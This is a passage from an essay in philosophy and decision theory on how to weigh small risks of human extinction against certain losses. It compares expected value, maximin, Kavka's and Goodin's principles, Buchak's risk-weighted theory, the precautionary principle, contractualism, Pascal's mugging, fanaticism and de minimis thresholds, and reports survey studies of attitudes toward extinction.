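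The New York Review of Books draws an unwelcome conclusion from the same calculations. As humanity becomes safer, its expected future grows longer, so the next permanent reduction in risk becomes more valuable. People today would owe ever greater sacrifices to the future, until they were bankrupt. This is a serious objection to maximising expected value without limit, but a weak one to modest spending now. The same review reports that the world spends less than a hundredth as much on preventing technological self-destruction as on ice cream.

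### A future that might not be good

All these figures depend on the assumption that future lives would be worth living. If there were a 60% chance of a good future and a 40% chance of an equally bad one, the expected value would be a fifth of the original. Bostrom's 10^16 lives would count as 2,000 trillion, and the break-even probability would rise from one in 10 billion to one in 2 billion. At even odds, the good and bad futures would cancel out, and only present lives would matter. If a bad future were more likely than a good one, extinction could even have the higher expected value.

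Optimists reply that a civilisation able to survive its own technology could also use it to reduce disease, poverty and injustice. They can add that survivors could still improve a bad future, whereas extinction is irreversible. The second point is persuasive when the people who suffer have some power to change things, but it fails for a permanent dictatorship, one of the outcomes that worry people most. The break-even probability is less sensitive to moderate doubts about the quality of the future than to doubts about whether future people count, but it changes completely as good and bad futures become almost equally likely.

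### Testing Parfit's guess about other people

Schubert and his co-authors tested Parfit's prediction on members of the public. They replaced peace with "no catastrophe" and nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and had the lesser catastrophe kill 80% of people instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and the lesser catastrophe, or between the lesser catastrophe and extinction. Anyone who chose the second difference judged extinction to be uniquely bad.

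The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. One version was about zebras, and in another the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. In a third, participants read that humanity could recover from the lesser catastrophe and go on to a long future, but could not recover from extinction, and they were asked to remember these long-term consequences. In the last version, survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression.

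| Version | British public (1,251 people) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Long-term consequences made salient | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right about most people, since fewer than a quarter of the British and American participants who answered the basic question judged extinction uniquely bad. A reminder about the long term roughly doubled the share in both countries. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims of the catastrophe and overlook what would follow. The zebra and sterilisation results support this, because both versions reduce immediate human suffering. However, the effect of sterilisation was not statistically significant in the American sample.

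The percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes differently, but that doesn't explain the change, because the share of all British participants who judged extinction uniquely bad also rose, from 19% to 39%, when they were reminded of the long term. A more serious concern is that the reminder may have hinted at the expected answer. Even after reading it, half of the British participants still thought the first difference greater, so inattention to the long term cannot fully explain that view. In a separate study, 86% of people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause judged extinction uniquely bad without any prompt.

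The same team ran the American and student replications. The newest follow-up, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), again found that most people think extinction would be bad. The share was 66% to 70% in its American and Chinese samples, compared with 78% of Americans in the 2019 paper. The follow-up did not repeat Parfit's comparison.

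Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answers were 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Both are far above any break-even probability in the table, but being the top priority is a much stricter standard than outweighing a loss of one million lives. In another experiment, some Americans first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for people who had not considered the city, but they did not give preventing extinction higher priority relative to issues such as healthcare. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value did not change priorities either. People may care more about present needs, or they may not connect abstract probabilities with practical choices.

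Distance in time also seems to matter. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) found that the further away a future generation was, the more certainty people required before they would save ten of its members instead of one person today. Most of this research relies on volunteers from online panels. The Oregon Research Institute plans nationally representative surveys in the United States for *The End of the World*, a project that began in May 2025.

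These surveys show that many people's answers about whether extinction is uniquely bad depend on whether they have thought about the future, so a quick first answer is weak evidence for either side. The surveys cannot show which side is right.

### When a small chance dominates a decision

Broome explains why an unlikely disaster can matter more than any likely outcome. A house will probably never catch fire, but a fire would be so bad that even a small chance of one can justify buying an extinguisher. Broome sympathises with climate scientists who concentrate on the most likely amounts of warming, since there is more evidence about those than about the extremes, but he thinks the extremes may matter more. More than half of the estimates he considered gave at least a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 6.7°C. He thought warming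 on that scale could cause the population to collapse and might lead to extinction. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since narrowed the range, judging 2°C to 5°C very likely in 2021, but Broome's reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figure.

A small chance of catastrophe can dominate a decision, but it does not always do so. Broome compares the tens of millions of deaths that the World Health Organization expected from likely climate change with a one in a hundred chance of a catastrophe that kills billions. The expected deaths from the catastrophe are also in the tens of millions, so the two are about equally important.

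The balance changes if we count the people who would never be born. Extinction within the next few thousand years would prevent tens of trillions of lives, by what Broome calls a very conservative estimate. One hundredth of just 10 trillion is 100 billion, more than a thousand times the expected deaths from likely climate change. To say that the small chance dominates, one must first judge whether it is bad for those people never to exist. Experts on climate, nuclear weapons or AI can't settle that by measurement. Broome leaves the question open, and says that moral philosophers have worked on the value of population for decades and found it particularly hard.

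## Whether certainty should count for more than probability

Expected value gives certainty no special weight, so the certain loss of one life counts the same as a 1% chance of losing a hundred. Snow gave it extra weight when he said that a sane man would always choose a risk over a certainty. Philosophers have since proposed more careful alternatives to expected value, most of which give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes rather than the certain ones.

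### Testing Snow's rule

Anyone who followed Snow's rule would refuse a vaccination, because it is certain to scratch the skin, while going without it may carry a small risk of death. They would also choose a 99% chance of losing a leg over the certain loss of a toe.

The rule does work in one kind of case. Suppose the certain loss is L and the alternative is a probability p of a loss D. By expected value, the risk is better if

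p × D < L

If D is no larger than L, this holds for every p below one, so nobody needs to estimate p. Snow's choice did not clearly meet this condition. His certain harm could have been as small as two accidents at remote air bases, while a test ban might have let the Soviet Union cheat and gain a military advantage, which could have led to something much worse.

The reasoning Snow used to argue for arms control can also support confrontation. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, notes that President Kennedy justified risking nuclear war over Cuba as necessary "to avoid certain war later". Both arguments depend on the claim that the alternative is certain disaster, which is usually the hardest part to prove.

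In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012), the astronomer Martin Rees made the opposite judgement to Snow's. He would not have risked a one in three, or even a one in six, chance of a nuclear disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people, even if the alternative had been a certain Soviet invasion of Western Europe. He grants that deterrence worked in a sense, but argues that someone who plays Russian roulette will also probably survive, and that the gamble is still unwise unless the stakes are astonishingly high.

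Expected value alone is enough to support Rees. If the war would have killed 300 million people, a one in six chance of it means 50 million expected deaths, so the gamble made sense only if an invasion would have been at least that bad. At a 1% chance, expected deaths fall to 3 million, and some people who agree with Rees at one in six might then prefer the risk. His example is a good reason to reject Snow's rule, but it doesn't show that people should always prefer the certain loss.

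### The certainty effect

Snow's rule is easy to refute, yet it sounds like common sense. A puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953 partly explains why. In *Prospect Theory*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a version of the puzzle with smaller sums by asking 72 people to make two imaginary choices between amounts of Israeli pounds.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
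| --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | 2,400 for certain (82% chose this) | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing (18%) |
| Second choice | 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing (17%) | 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing (83%) |

The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options. Under expected utility theory, the version of expected value that measures each outcome by how much the person cares about it, removing the same thing from both options should not change which is better. If u(x) is the value of receiving x, and u(0) = 0, the majority's first answer requires 0.34 × u(2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u(2,500). Its second answer requires the reverse, so no set of values can satisfy both.

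People apparently care more about raising their chance of winning something from 99% to 100% than from 33% to 34%. Kahneman and Tversky called this the certainty effect. It makes people cautious when they stand to gain. In another of their experiments, 80% of participants preferred a guaranteed 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000.

The effect reverses for losses, which is the case that matters for Snow. When people were offered a certain loss of 3,000 or an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% took the gamble, although its expected loss was larger, at 3,200. When the experimenters cut both probabilities to a quarter, making the choice a 25% chance of losing 3,000 or a 20% chance of losing 4,000, only 42% risked the larger loss. Many people will evidently accept a larger expected loss to avoid a certain one.

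The two psychologists later found that wording could change which option people chose when lives were at stake. In their example, a disease was expected to kill 600 people. When the options were to save 200 people for certain or to take a one in three chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a two in three chance of 600 deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Snow described his alternative as a certain disaster, and this kind of wording makes a gamble more attractive. If he had described the same forecast in terms of the cities that would survive, his audience might have been more cautious.

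These experiments explain why people find the rule persuasive, but they don't show whether it is right. Goodin cites the certainty effect to show that many people naturally reason about certainties, and he accepts that other arguments are needed to justify doing so.

### A test case

One choice is enough to compare the rules philosophers have proposed. Suppose a government has two options. The first will certainly kill one million people. The second carries a 1% chance of human extinction and otherwise does no harm.

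If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the second option has an expected loss of 80 million lives, so by expected value the government should accept the million deaths. If the chance of extinction is instead 0.01%, the expected loss is 800,000 lives, slightly fewer than the million deaths, so the government should take the risk.

### Maximin

The simplest cautious rule is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of the first option is a million deaths and that of the second is extinction, so under this rule the government should accept the million deaths. Its decision would be the same whether the chance of extinction were 0.01% or one in a trillion.

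The main objection is to that indifference to probability. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Ethics of the Bomb* objects that, in the nuclear case, looking only at the worst and best scenarios leaves out how likely each one is. Goodin also wants to do without probabilities, but he rejects maximin because he thinks it neglects outcomes that are almost as bad as the worst one and the number of ways each outcome could come about.

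The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, thought it reasonable only in unusual circumstances. People must be unable to judge the probabilities reliably, they must care little about anything they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options must have outcomes that they could hardly accept. Extinction is such an outcome. But the government stands to gain a million lives by taking the risk, and it should not care little about those.

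Maximin also gives no guidance when every option carries some risk of extinction, as real options do. A government that accepted the million deaths would still face extinction risks from asteroids and engineered diseases. Extinction would be the worst possible outcome whatever the government did, so maximin would give it no reason to prefer a one-in-a-million risk of extinction to a one-in-two risk.

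### Kavka's principle

In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka considered a superpower deciding whether to keep its nuclear deterrent. Keeping it would risk nuclear war, while giving it up would bring a greater risk of a lesser disaster, domination by its rival. Kavka thought that neither expected utility nor maximin suited this choice. He proposed that people in this position should choose the option with the lowest probability of any disaster. The principle is for people who can rank the outcomes by severity and the options by risk, but who have no reliable numbers for either. He concluded that nuclear deterrence was permissible from a utilitarian point of view.

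In the test case, a million deaths is plainly a disaster, so the probability of disaster is 100% under the first option and 1% under the second. By Kavka's principle, the government should therefore risk extinction, and this would be true whether the risk was 0.01% or 99%. When one of the disasters is certain, Kavka's principle always gives the same answer as Snow's rule.

Nobody should accept that answer at 99%, so the principle needs a limit on how much worse one disaster can be than the other. Suppose disarmament carried a 10% chance of domination and deterrence a 2% chance of nuclear war. Deterrence would then have the lower expected loss only if nuclear war were less than five times as bad as domination. In general, the option with the lower probability of disaster also has the lower expected loss only when the ratio between the two losses is smaller than the ratio between the two probabilities.

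Extinction usually exceeds this limit. In the test case, it would kill 8,000 times as many people as the first option but is only 100 times less likely. If the chance of extinction is 0.01%, it is 10,000 times less likely, and Kavka's principle gives the same answer as expected value as long as only living people count. If future people count too, the answers differ again, even with only the 60 billion lives of a future that stays dangerous.

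Kavka could reply that his principle is meant for people who don't have such numbers. But to tell whether the principle is safe to use, they need at least a rough idea of how much worse one disaster is than the other. Anyone who thinks nuclear war might end humanity has good reason to doubt that the principle is safe. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) preferred to lower the probability of the much worse outcome, unless doing so raised the probability of the lesser one by significantly more.

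### Goodin's moral certainties

Goodin started from the same lack of reliable numbers but reached the opposite conclusion about deterrence. He argued in the 1980s that a few decades without nuclear war were too short a record to judge from, that theories of how wars start contradict one another, and that people are usually too confident in their own estimates. Experts could not agree whether cruise missiles or the spread of nuclear weapons made an all-out war more or less likely. Since defenders of deterrence can claim only that it will probably work, he compared relying on it to betting the family home without knowing the odds.

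He proposed replacing probabilities with three categories, the impossible, the possible and the certain. A government should make a terrible outcome impossible if it can, and otherwise it should at least keep the outcome from becoming certain. Goodin recommends ignoring probabilities entirely in either of two situations:

1. The possible loss is infinite, or so large that it may as well be.
2. The choice could make a morally important difference, estimates of the probabilities are highly unreliable, and judgements about what is possible or impossible are highly reliable.

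He believed that both applied to nuclear weapons. He argued that all-out nuclear war would become impossible if one of the two superpowers gave up its nuclear weapons and kept only defensive conventional forces. This assumes that only two very large arsenals exist and that the remaining nuclear superpower is neither irrational nor bent on genocide. He accepted that smaller nuclear attacks could still happen.

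The philosopher Douglas Lackey objected that by this reasoning people should clear their homes of everything that could kill, to make it impossible for them to commit murder there. Goodin replied that people have long experience of kitchen knives and can estimate how rarely anyone uses one for murder, whereas experience of nuclear weapons is too short for an estimate. This is a good reply about knives, but it makes Goodin's method a substitute for missing probabilities rather than a better way to reason.

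Goodin's judgements of what is impossible are also less secure than his method requires. He calls an outcome impossible when no credible scenario leads to it, and he admits that credibility comes in degrees. The historian Marc Trachtenberg pointed out that if war had broken out around 1950, when the United States far outmatched the Soviet Union in atomic weapons, the United States would almost certainly have dropped every bomb it had on the Soviet Union. Goodin answered that American planners had in mind a massive Soviet invasion of Europe, which a country with only defensive forces could not carry out. His answer may be right, but it relies on a prediction about how leaders would behave, and he considers such predictions too unreliable to support deterrence.

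In the test case, the first option makes extinction impossible but makes a million deaths certain. Goodin allows trade-offs of this kind and holds that the more important goal should take priority. Preventing extinction matters more than preventing a million deaths, so the government should accept the deaths, whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 0.01%.

This answer works only if the policy eliminates the risk entirely. Suppose a government policy would cause a million deaths but cut the chance of extinction from 10% to one in a million. Extinction would still be possible, so the policy would get no credit under Goodin's method, even though it would save about 800 million lives in expectation. Few policies on nuclear weapons or any other technology can be expected to do more than reduce the risk.

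### Buchak's extra weight for bad outcomes

Another approach keeps the probabilities but gives bad outcomes more weight than expected value does. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, sets out this theory, which she calls risk-weighted expected utility. For an option with one bad and one good outcome, the value is

u(bad) + r(p) × (u(good) − u(bad))

Here p is the probability of the good outcome, and the function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person uses a function that lies below p, such as r(p) = p², so a good outcome has to be much better to make up for the chance of a bad one.

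Buchak's example is a choice between music school and law school. A successful musician's life is worth 10, a successful lawyer's is worth 1, and a failed career is worth nothing. The chance of success is 10% in music and 99% in law. Music has a slightly higher expected utility, 1 compared with 0.99. With r(p) = p², law has the higher risk-weighted expected utility, 0.98 compared with 0.1. Buchak thinks either choice is reasonable, because each person can decide how to balance avoiding the worst outcome against having a chance of the best.

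In the test case, the cautious person gives extinction a weight of 1 − r(p), where p is the chance of survival. If that chance is 99% and r(p) = p², the weight is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. Two per cent of 8 billion lives is 160 million, far more than a million, so the government should accept the million deaths. If the chance of extinction is 0.01%, the weight is about 0.02% and the weighted loss is 1.6 million lives. The government should still accept the certain deaths by this cautious standard, although by ordinary expected value it should now take the risk.

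With milder risk aversion, such as r(p) = p^1.2, the weighted loss from a 0.01% risk is about 960,000 lives, and the government should take the risk. This much risk aversion is still enough to produce both of the majority's choices in the Allais experiment, even if every extra pound is worth the same. On Buchak's theory, those choices can therefore be rational.

Buchak argues that when a government chooses for people whose attitude to risk it doesn't know, it should assume they would give bad outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person could. Climate policy affects many future people whose attitudes we can't know, so in her view it should be very cautious. The same argument seems to apply to extinction.

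Nobody knows how much caution is too much. For very small risks, r(p) = p² doubles the weight on extinction, and r(p) = p^10 multiplies it by ten. Buchak gives clear examples of excessive caution, such as giving up music despite a 98% chance of success, but she leaves a wide range of cases unsettled. The people who would die under the first option can also object that extra caution leads to more deaths on average, a million for certain rather than an expected 800,000.

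Her best answer to them is that averages matter less in a choice that people face only once. If someone repeats a small bet many times, the results even out, and cautious and bold people will usually choose alike, but nobody can repeat a gamble with extinction after losing it.

### The precautionary principle

Governments and international agreements often appeal to the precautionary principle when the science is uncertain. The weak version says that a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to put off precautions, and hardly anyone disputes that. The strong version, as Buchak describes it, requires serious measures against any serious harm that we can't rule out. She lists three criticisms of the strong version: it lacks an adequate justification, it is vague, and it directs attention to one kind of worst case although every policy carries some risk of harm. In the test case, the strong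 version would require the government to take serious measures against both extinction and a million deaths, which it can't do.

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson tried to make the principle precise. In one version, people should prefer whichever of two acts is less likely to lead to a fatal outcome, and be indifferent if both are equally likely to. "Fatal" here means catastrophic, and someone has to decide which outcomes count. If only extinction counts, the government should accept the million deaths. If a million deaths also counts, the government should risk extinction, because accepting the deaths is certain to be fatal and risking extinction is not. Lowering the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.01% doesn't change either conclusion.

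Peterson also proved that his version of the precautionary principle conflicts with a very weak principle, that other things being equal, it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely. Suppose two policies each carry a 1% chance of extinction. The first also has a 90% chance of killing a thousand people and a 9% chance of killing no one. The second reverses those last two probabilities. The second is obviously better, but because both are equally likely to cause extinction, the precautionary principle requires indifference between them.

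The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that this proves little about the cases where people want to use the principle, because in those cases they often can't say which outcome is more likely or compare the values at stake. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024), Rush Stewart answers him with a more general proof that holds even when some probabilities and some values can't be compared.

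A defender could drop the requirement of indifference and let other considerations decide between equally dangerous policies. Stewart acknowledges this, but he also proves a second result against a version of the principle without that requirement. Even setting that proof aside, the weaker principle is very strict. It would forbid raising the chance of extinction by one in a trillion to save a million lives, though that increase equals less than a hundredth of one expected death among people alive today.

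### The verdicts compared

The table shows what the government should do under each rule. "Accept" means accepting the million certain deaths, and "risk" means taking the chance of extinction.

| Rule | 1% chance of extinction | 0.01% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snow's rule | Risk | Risk |
| Expected value, counting 8 billion living people | Accept | Risk |
| Expected value, counting 60 billion lives | Accept | Accept |
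| Maximin | Accept | Accept |
| Kavka's principle, if it applies | Risk | Risk |
| Goodin's method | Accept | Accept |
| Buchak's theory, r(p) = p² | Accept | Accept |
| Buchak's theory, r(p) = p^1.2 | Accept | Risk |
| Precautionary principle, only extinction is fatal | Accept | Accept |
| Precautionary principle, a million deaths is also fatal | Risk | Risk |

The verdict reverses under only two of the rules, expected value with living people alone and the milder version of Buchak's theory. It would also reverse under the stricter version and under expected value with 60 billion lives if the risk were low enough. Under the other rules it would never reverse, however small the chance of extinction, and that is a serious fault in a rule for choosing between dangers. A government has to be able to give up some protection against a one in a trillion risk to stop a disaster that is under way.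 Buchak's theory is the most promising alternative to expected value because it considers both the size and the probability of each loss, though people still have to agree on how much caution is reasonable.

### Do predictable victims have a stronger claim?

Another reason to favour the million may be that we know they will die. *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* (Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt, 2016) examines a similar distinction. A statistical life is one that a policy would save without anyone knowing whose it is. Statistical lives are predictable when we can forecast fairly accurately how many people will die, and unpredictable when the deaths depend on an unlikely event.

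For example, a country might expect a thousand road deaths a year and also face a one in a thousand chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people. Both dangers kill a thousand people a year on average. Lipsitch and colleagues argue that society usually takes more care to prevent predictable deaths than less predictable ones, even when the expected number is the same. A summary by the Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, mentions two reasons for this: low probabilities are hard to estimate, and people often have rational incentives to neglect small risks. An official who improves a dangerous junction can point to fewer deaths within a few years, while one who prevents an unlikely disaster will probably never be able to show that their work made any difference.

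These reasons explain the difference in treatment, but they don't give the road victims a stronger moral claim. A death in a disaster is as bad for the victim and their family as a death on the road. If anything, a million deaths at once may do more harm than a million spread over a thousand years, because they could overwhelm hospitals and governments and lead to further deaths. Predictability does have practical value, because officials who know how many people a road programme will save, but can only guess at the effect of a disaster programme, have good reason to trust the first estimate more.

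Contractualism, a moral theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, offers a different way to compare the claims. Roughly, a policy is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. Each person objects on their own behalf, and small complaints from many people don't add up to outweigh a large complaint from one. Many contractualists measure a complaint by the risk the person faces beforehand.

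Suppose nobody knows who the million victims will be, and everyone in the world is equally likely to be among them. Each person then has a one in 8,000 chance of dying under the first option and a one in 100 chance under the second. Everyone has reason to prefer the first option, although it makes a million deaths certain, because no particular person is certain to die. If the chance of extinction is 0.01%, each person's risk under the second option is one in 10,000, and everyone has reason to prefer the second. On this view, predictable victims have no special claim, and the verdicts match those of an expected value calculation that counts only people now alive.

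Rees raised a similar question about the Cold War in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asking what odds of nuclear war European citizens would have accepted if asked for their informed consent. If a nuclear war would have killed half of them, a one in six chance of war meant a one in twelve chance of death for each. Many people might have preferred occupation to that risk.

The contractualist answer changes if the victims are known in advance. Suppose the million people all live in one city, which the first option would destroy. That option would mean certain death for each resident and no risk for anyone else, while the second would give everyone a 1% risk of death. Because contractualism doesn't add together different people's complaints, each resident's complaint outweighs anyone else's, and the government should risk extinction to spare the city.

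The same reasoning would hold for any chance of extinction below 50%, even if the first option killed only one known person. Hardly anyone would accept a 49% chance of human extinction to save one life. This is a strong objection to comparing complaints one at a time when the numbers of people affected differ so much. A contractualist could instead measure each complaint by the harm someone actually suffers, whatever the odds beforehand. But then even a tiny risk of death could give someone a full complaint, and it would be hard to justify building roads or flying aeroplanes.

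## Very small and unreliable probabilities

When choices are ranked by expected value, even a tiny probability can decide between them if the stakes are large enough. With Bostrom's 10^16 future lives at stake, a one in 10 billion chance of extinction is as bad as a million certain deaths, and a one in 10^16 chance is as bad as one certain death. Bostrom has suggested that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point might be a hundred times as important as saving a million people. But nobody could measure a change that small, or tell whether a given policy had raised the risk or lowered it. Buchak's theory doesn't solve this problem, because it gives small chances of terrible outcomes even more weight.

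### Pascal's mugging

A stranger stops a woman in the street and demands her wallet. If she refuses, he says, he will order a nuclear strike that kills several billion people. She doesn't believe him, but even if she thinks there is only a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth, keeping the wallet has an expected loss of several lives, so by expected value she should hand it over. If she lowers the probability to one in a trillion, he can point out that the war would also prevent all later generations from existing.

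Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after the French mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance that God exists is reason enough to believe, because the reward would be infinite. In Pascal's mugging, a very large but finite reward is enough.

One reply is that bigger threats are less credible. If a threat to kill a thousand times as many people is also a thousand times less likely to be true, the expected loss stays the same and the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating. This is plausible for threats from strangers in the street, but nobody has shown that credibility always falls as fast as the threat grows.

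Another reply comes from an objection to Pascal's own wager. Leben points out in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* that there are many possible gods, and some might punish people for believing in the wrong one. Similarly, the stranger might be a madman who will order the strike only if the woman pays. If the two possibilities are equally likely, they cancel out. But their probabilities have to be almost exactly equal, because with 10^16 lives at stake, a difference of one in a trillion is worth 10,000 lives in expectation, which still far outweighs the loss of a wallet.

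### Fanaticism and the cost of rejecting it

The mugging is an extreme case of what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that for any certain good and any probability above zero, there is some finite good so large that having that probability of getting it is better than the certain good. Ranking options by expected value implies fanaticism if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. For example, a one in a trillion chance of an outcome worth more than a trillion lives would rank above saving one life for certain.

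Harris's *Summary: In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor choosing which of two charities to give £1,500. One would spend it on mosquito nets and very probably save a life. The other hopes to build computer simulations of brains that would allow valuable lives to continue indefinitely, but admits that this is probably physically impossible. If the possible future is large enough, giving to the second charity has the higher expected value. Many people find that choice unacceptable, because a child would almost certainly die for a project that would almost certainly fail.

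Broome thinks there must be a limit to how bad anything on a finite planet can be. Such a limit would exclude the most extreme cases, but not all of them. If the limit were 10^16 lives, a one in 10^15 chance of saving the future would still outweigh saving one life for certain.

Rejecting fanaticism altogether is difficult. Suppose a patient is certain to live for one more healthy year. A doctor offers a drug that gives her a 99% chance of two years and a 1% chance of immediate death, and she accepts. The doctor then offers more swaps, each of which doubles the number of years and cuts her chance of getting them by another 1%. Every swap looks like an improvement, but after 1,000 of them she has only a one in 23,000 chance of surviving the day.

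Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of such choices must have one of three unattractive features:

1. It is reckless, and recommends giving up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of an enormous one. The patient should accept every swap.
2. It is timid, and permits people to pass up a gain of any size to avoid a tiny increase in risk. At some point the patient may refuse a swap, however many years it offers.
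3. It is non-transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Each swap is an improvement, but the last offer is worse than the first.

In everyday life, people avoid both recklessness and timidity. Francis, in *Summary: A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, says it would be timid to run out of toilet paper rather than risk being hit by a car on the way to the shop, and reckless to borrow £20,000 for a party because you have a lottery ticket. But Beckstead and Thomas's result applies to theories that have to cover stakes of any size.

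Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts the first option because he thinks the alternatives are worse. People who reject fanaticism must turn down attractive trades like the patient's. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability matter a great deal. And they will often fail to rank two gambles the way they already know they would if they learned more.

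Wilkinson also argues that the choices of people who reject fanaticism may depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Suppose someone avoids fanaticism by putting a ceiling on the total value of the world's history, so that each extra happy life adds less as the total approaches the ceiling. The value of saving a million lives now would then depend on how well things had gone in the past. A government might have to consult historians of Egypt before deciding whether to take a risk with nuclear weapons, even though nothing it did could affect the ancient Egyptians.

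These arguments make fanaticism harder to dismiss, though its conclusion about the mugging remains just as hard to accept. Timidity may be the least troublesome of the three features in practice, because no government receives offers of unlimited size.

### Infinite losses

Don Howard, a philosopher of science, says people who warn of doom commit what he calls the "apocalyptic fallacy". He argues in *AI vs The Bomb* that if someone assigns an infinite loss to an outcome, that outcome outweighs everything else in a cost-benefit analysis, however unlikely it is, making it impossible to weigh the options.

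A medical example from Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, shows how bad this is. A patient will die without treatment, and a doctor can choose from three drugs that all cure the disease. The first has a 20% chance of causing a fatal reaction, the second 1%, and the third one in 100 million. The doctor should obviously choose the third. But if a death is an infinite loss, all three drugs have the same infinite expected loss, and so does giving no drug.

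Howard's charge is fair against Schell, who treated extinction as infinitely bad. It also applies to Leben, who calls the destruction of humanity by AI an infinite loss. Leben considers only plausible catastrophes, to exclude far-fetched dangers. He then adds a second plausible catastrophe, that humanity might die out because it lacked an advanced AI to protect it. He concludes that the two infinite losses cancel out, so the ordinary benefits of AI justify building it. But by this reasoning the losses would also cancel out if the chance of extinction were 30% with AI and 1% without it.

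The charge does not apply to anyone who treats the loss as finite, however large. That includes Parfit, whose argument needed only a future worth more than about 8 billion lives, and people who count only those now alive. Howard directs the charge at a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People can sign that statement without thinking any loss is infinite.

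Howard separately objects that there is no scientific basis for predicting extinction from AI, whereas warnings about nuclear weapons rest on solid science. His demand for evidence is reasonable, but he applies it unevenly. He says a nuclear winter would kill nearly all higher plants and animals, which goes well beyond what the models of nuclear famine show.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The obvious solution is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Risk managers call such risks *de minimis*, meaning too small to bother with. This is roughly the opposite of the strong precautionary principle. With a threshold of one in a million, the woman can keep her wallet. The published nuclear chain's estimate of extinction risk, about 5.5 in 10 billion a year, would also count as zero.

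The trouble is that small risks add up. Suppose humanity faces a thousand independent risks of extinction, each with a probability of 9 in 10 million. Each is below the threshold, so a government would ignore them all. But the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (1 − 0.0000009)^1000 ≈ 0.09%

This is 900 times the threshold and amounts to about 7.2 million expected deaths among people alive today. Dividing a large risk into short periods can also make it seem negligible. For example, a 1% annual chance of a nuclear detonation is only about one in 3 billion per second.

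A defender of ignoring probabilities below a threshold could add up related risks first, but it is hard to say which risks belong together. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million pills, of which ten are poisoned and the rest cure headaches. With a threshold of one in 5 million, the chance of picking any particular poisoned pill is negligible, but the chance of picking one of the ten is not. Whether someone may hand a pill to a friend then depends on how they describe the outcomes. If they count each pill as a separate outcome, every outcome falls below the threshold, including the harmless ones, and they have none left to base a calculation on.

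A threshold also distorts the value of safety measures. Cutting a risk from 1.1 in a million to 0.9 in a million would count as removing it completely, while cutting it from 0.9 in a million to zero would count for nothing, even though that reduction is four and a half times as large.

In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) conclude that thresholds have no place in a theory of how people ought to decide. They argue that the principle either recommends ignoring things nobody should ignore, such as the certainty that someone will die, or is unusable by ordinary people with limited time and information. The first problem arises, for example, in a lottery that kills one of 10 million people at random. Each person's risk is one in 10 million, but somebody is certain to die.

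Smith tries to keep the threshold by basing it on how abnormal an outcome would be, rather than how improbable. The more explanation an outcome would need if it happened, the more abnormal it is. A fatal crash on a short drive to the pharmacy would need a special explanation, such as a brake failure, so a driver may ignore the possibility. Picking a poisoned pill at random from the pile would need no special explanation, so nobody may ignore that possibility, even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned. After excluding the abnormal outcomes, a person weighs the rest by their ordinary probabilities.

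In Smith's system, "A or B" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. This solves the problem with the pills, because splitting a risk into pieces doesn't allow people to ignore it. But risks that are each abnormal enough to ignore can also be ignored when combined. An accidental nuclear explosion would need a special explanation, such as several safety devices failing at once. If that makes an explosion abnormal enough to ignore in any one year, people can also ignore the possibility of one at some point in the next thousand years, even though at 1% a year it is almost certain. People who used Smith's threshold could therefore ignore exactly the kind of accumulated danger that worried Snow.

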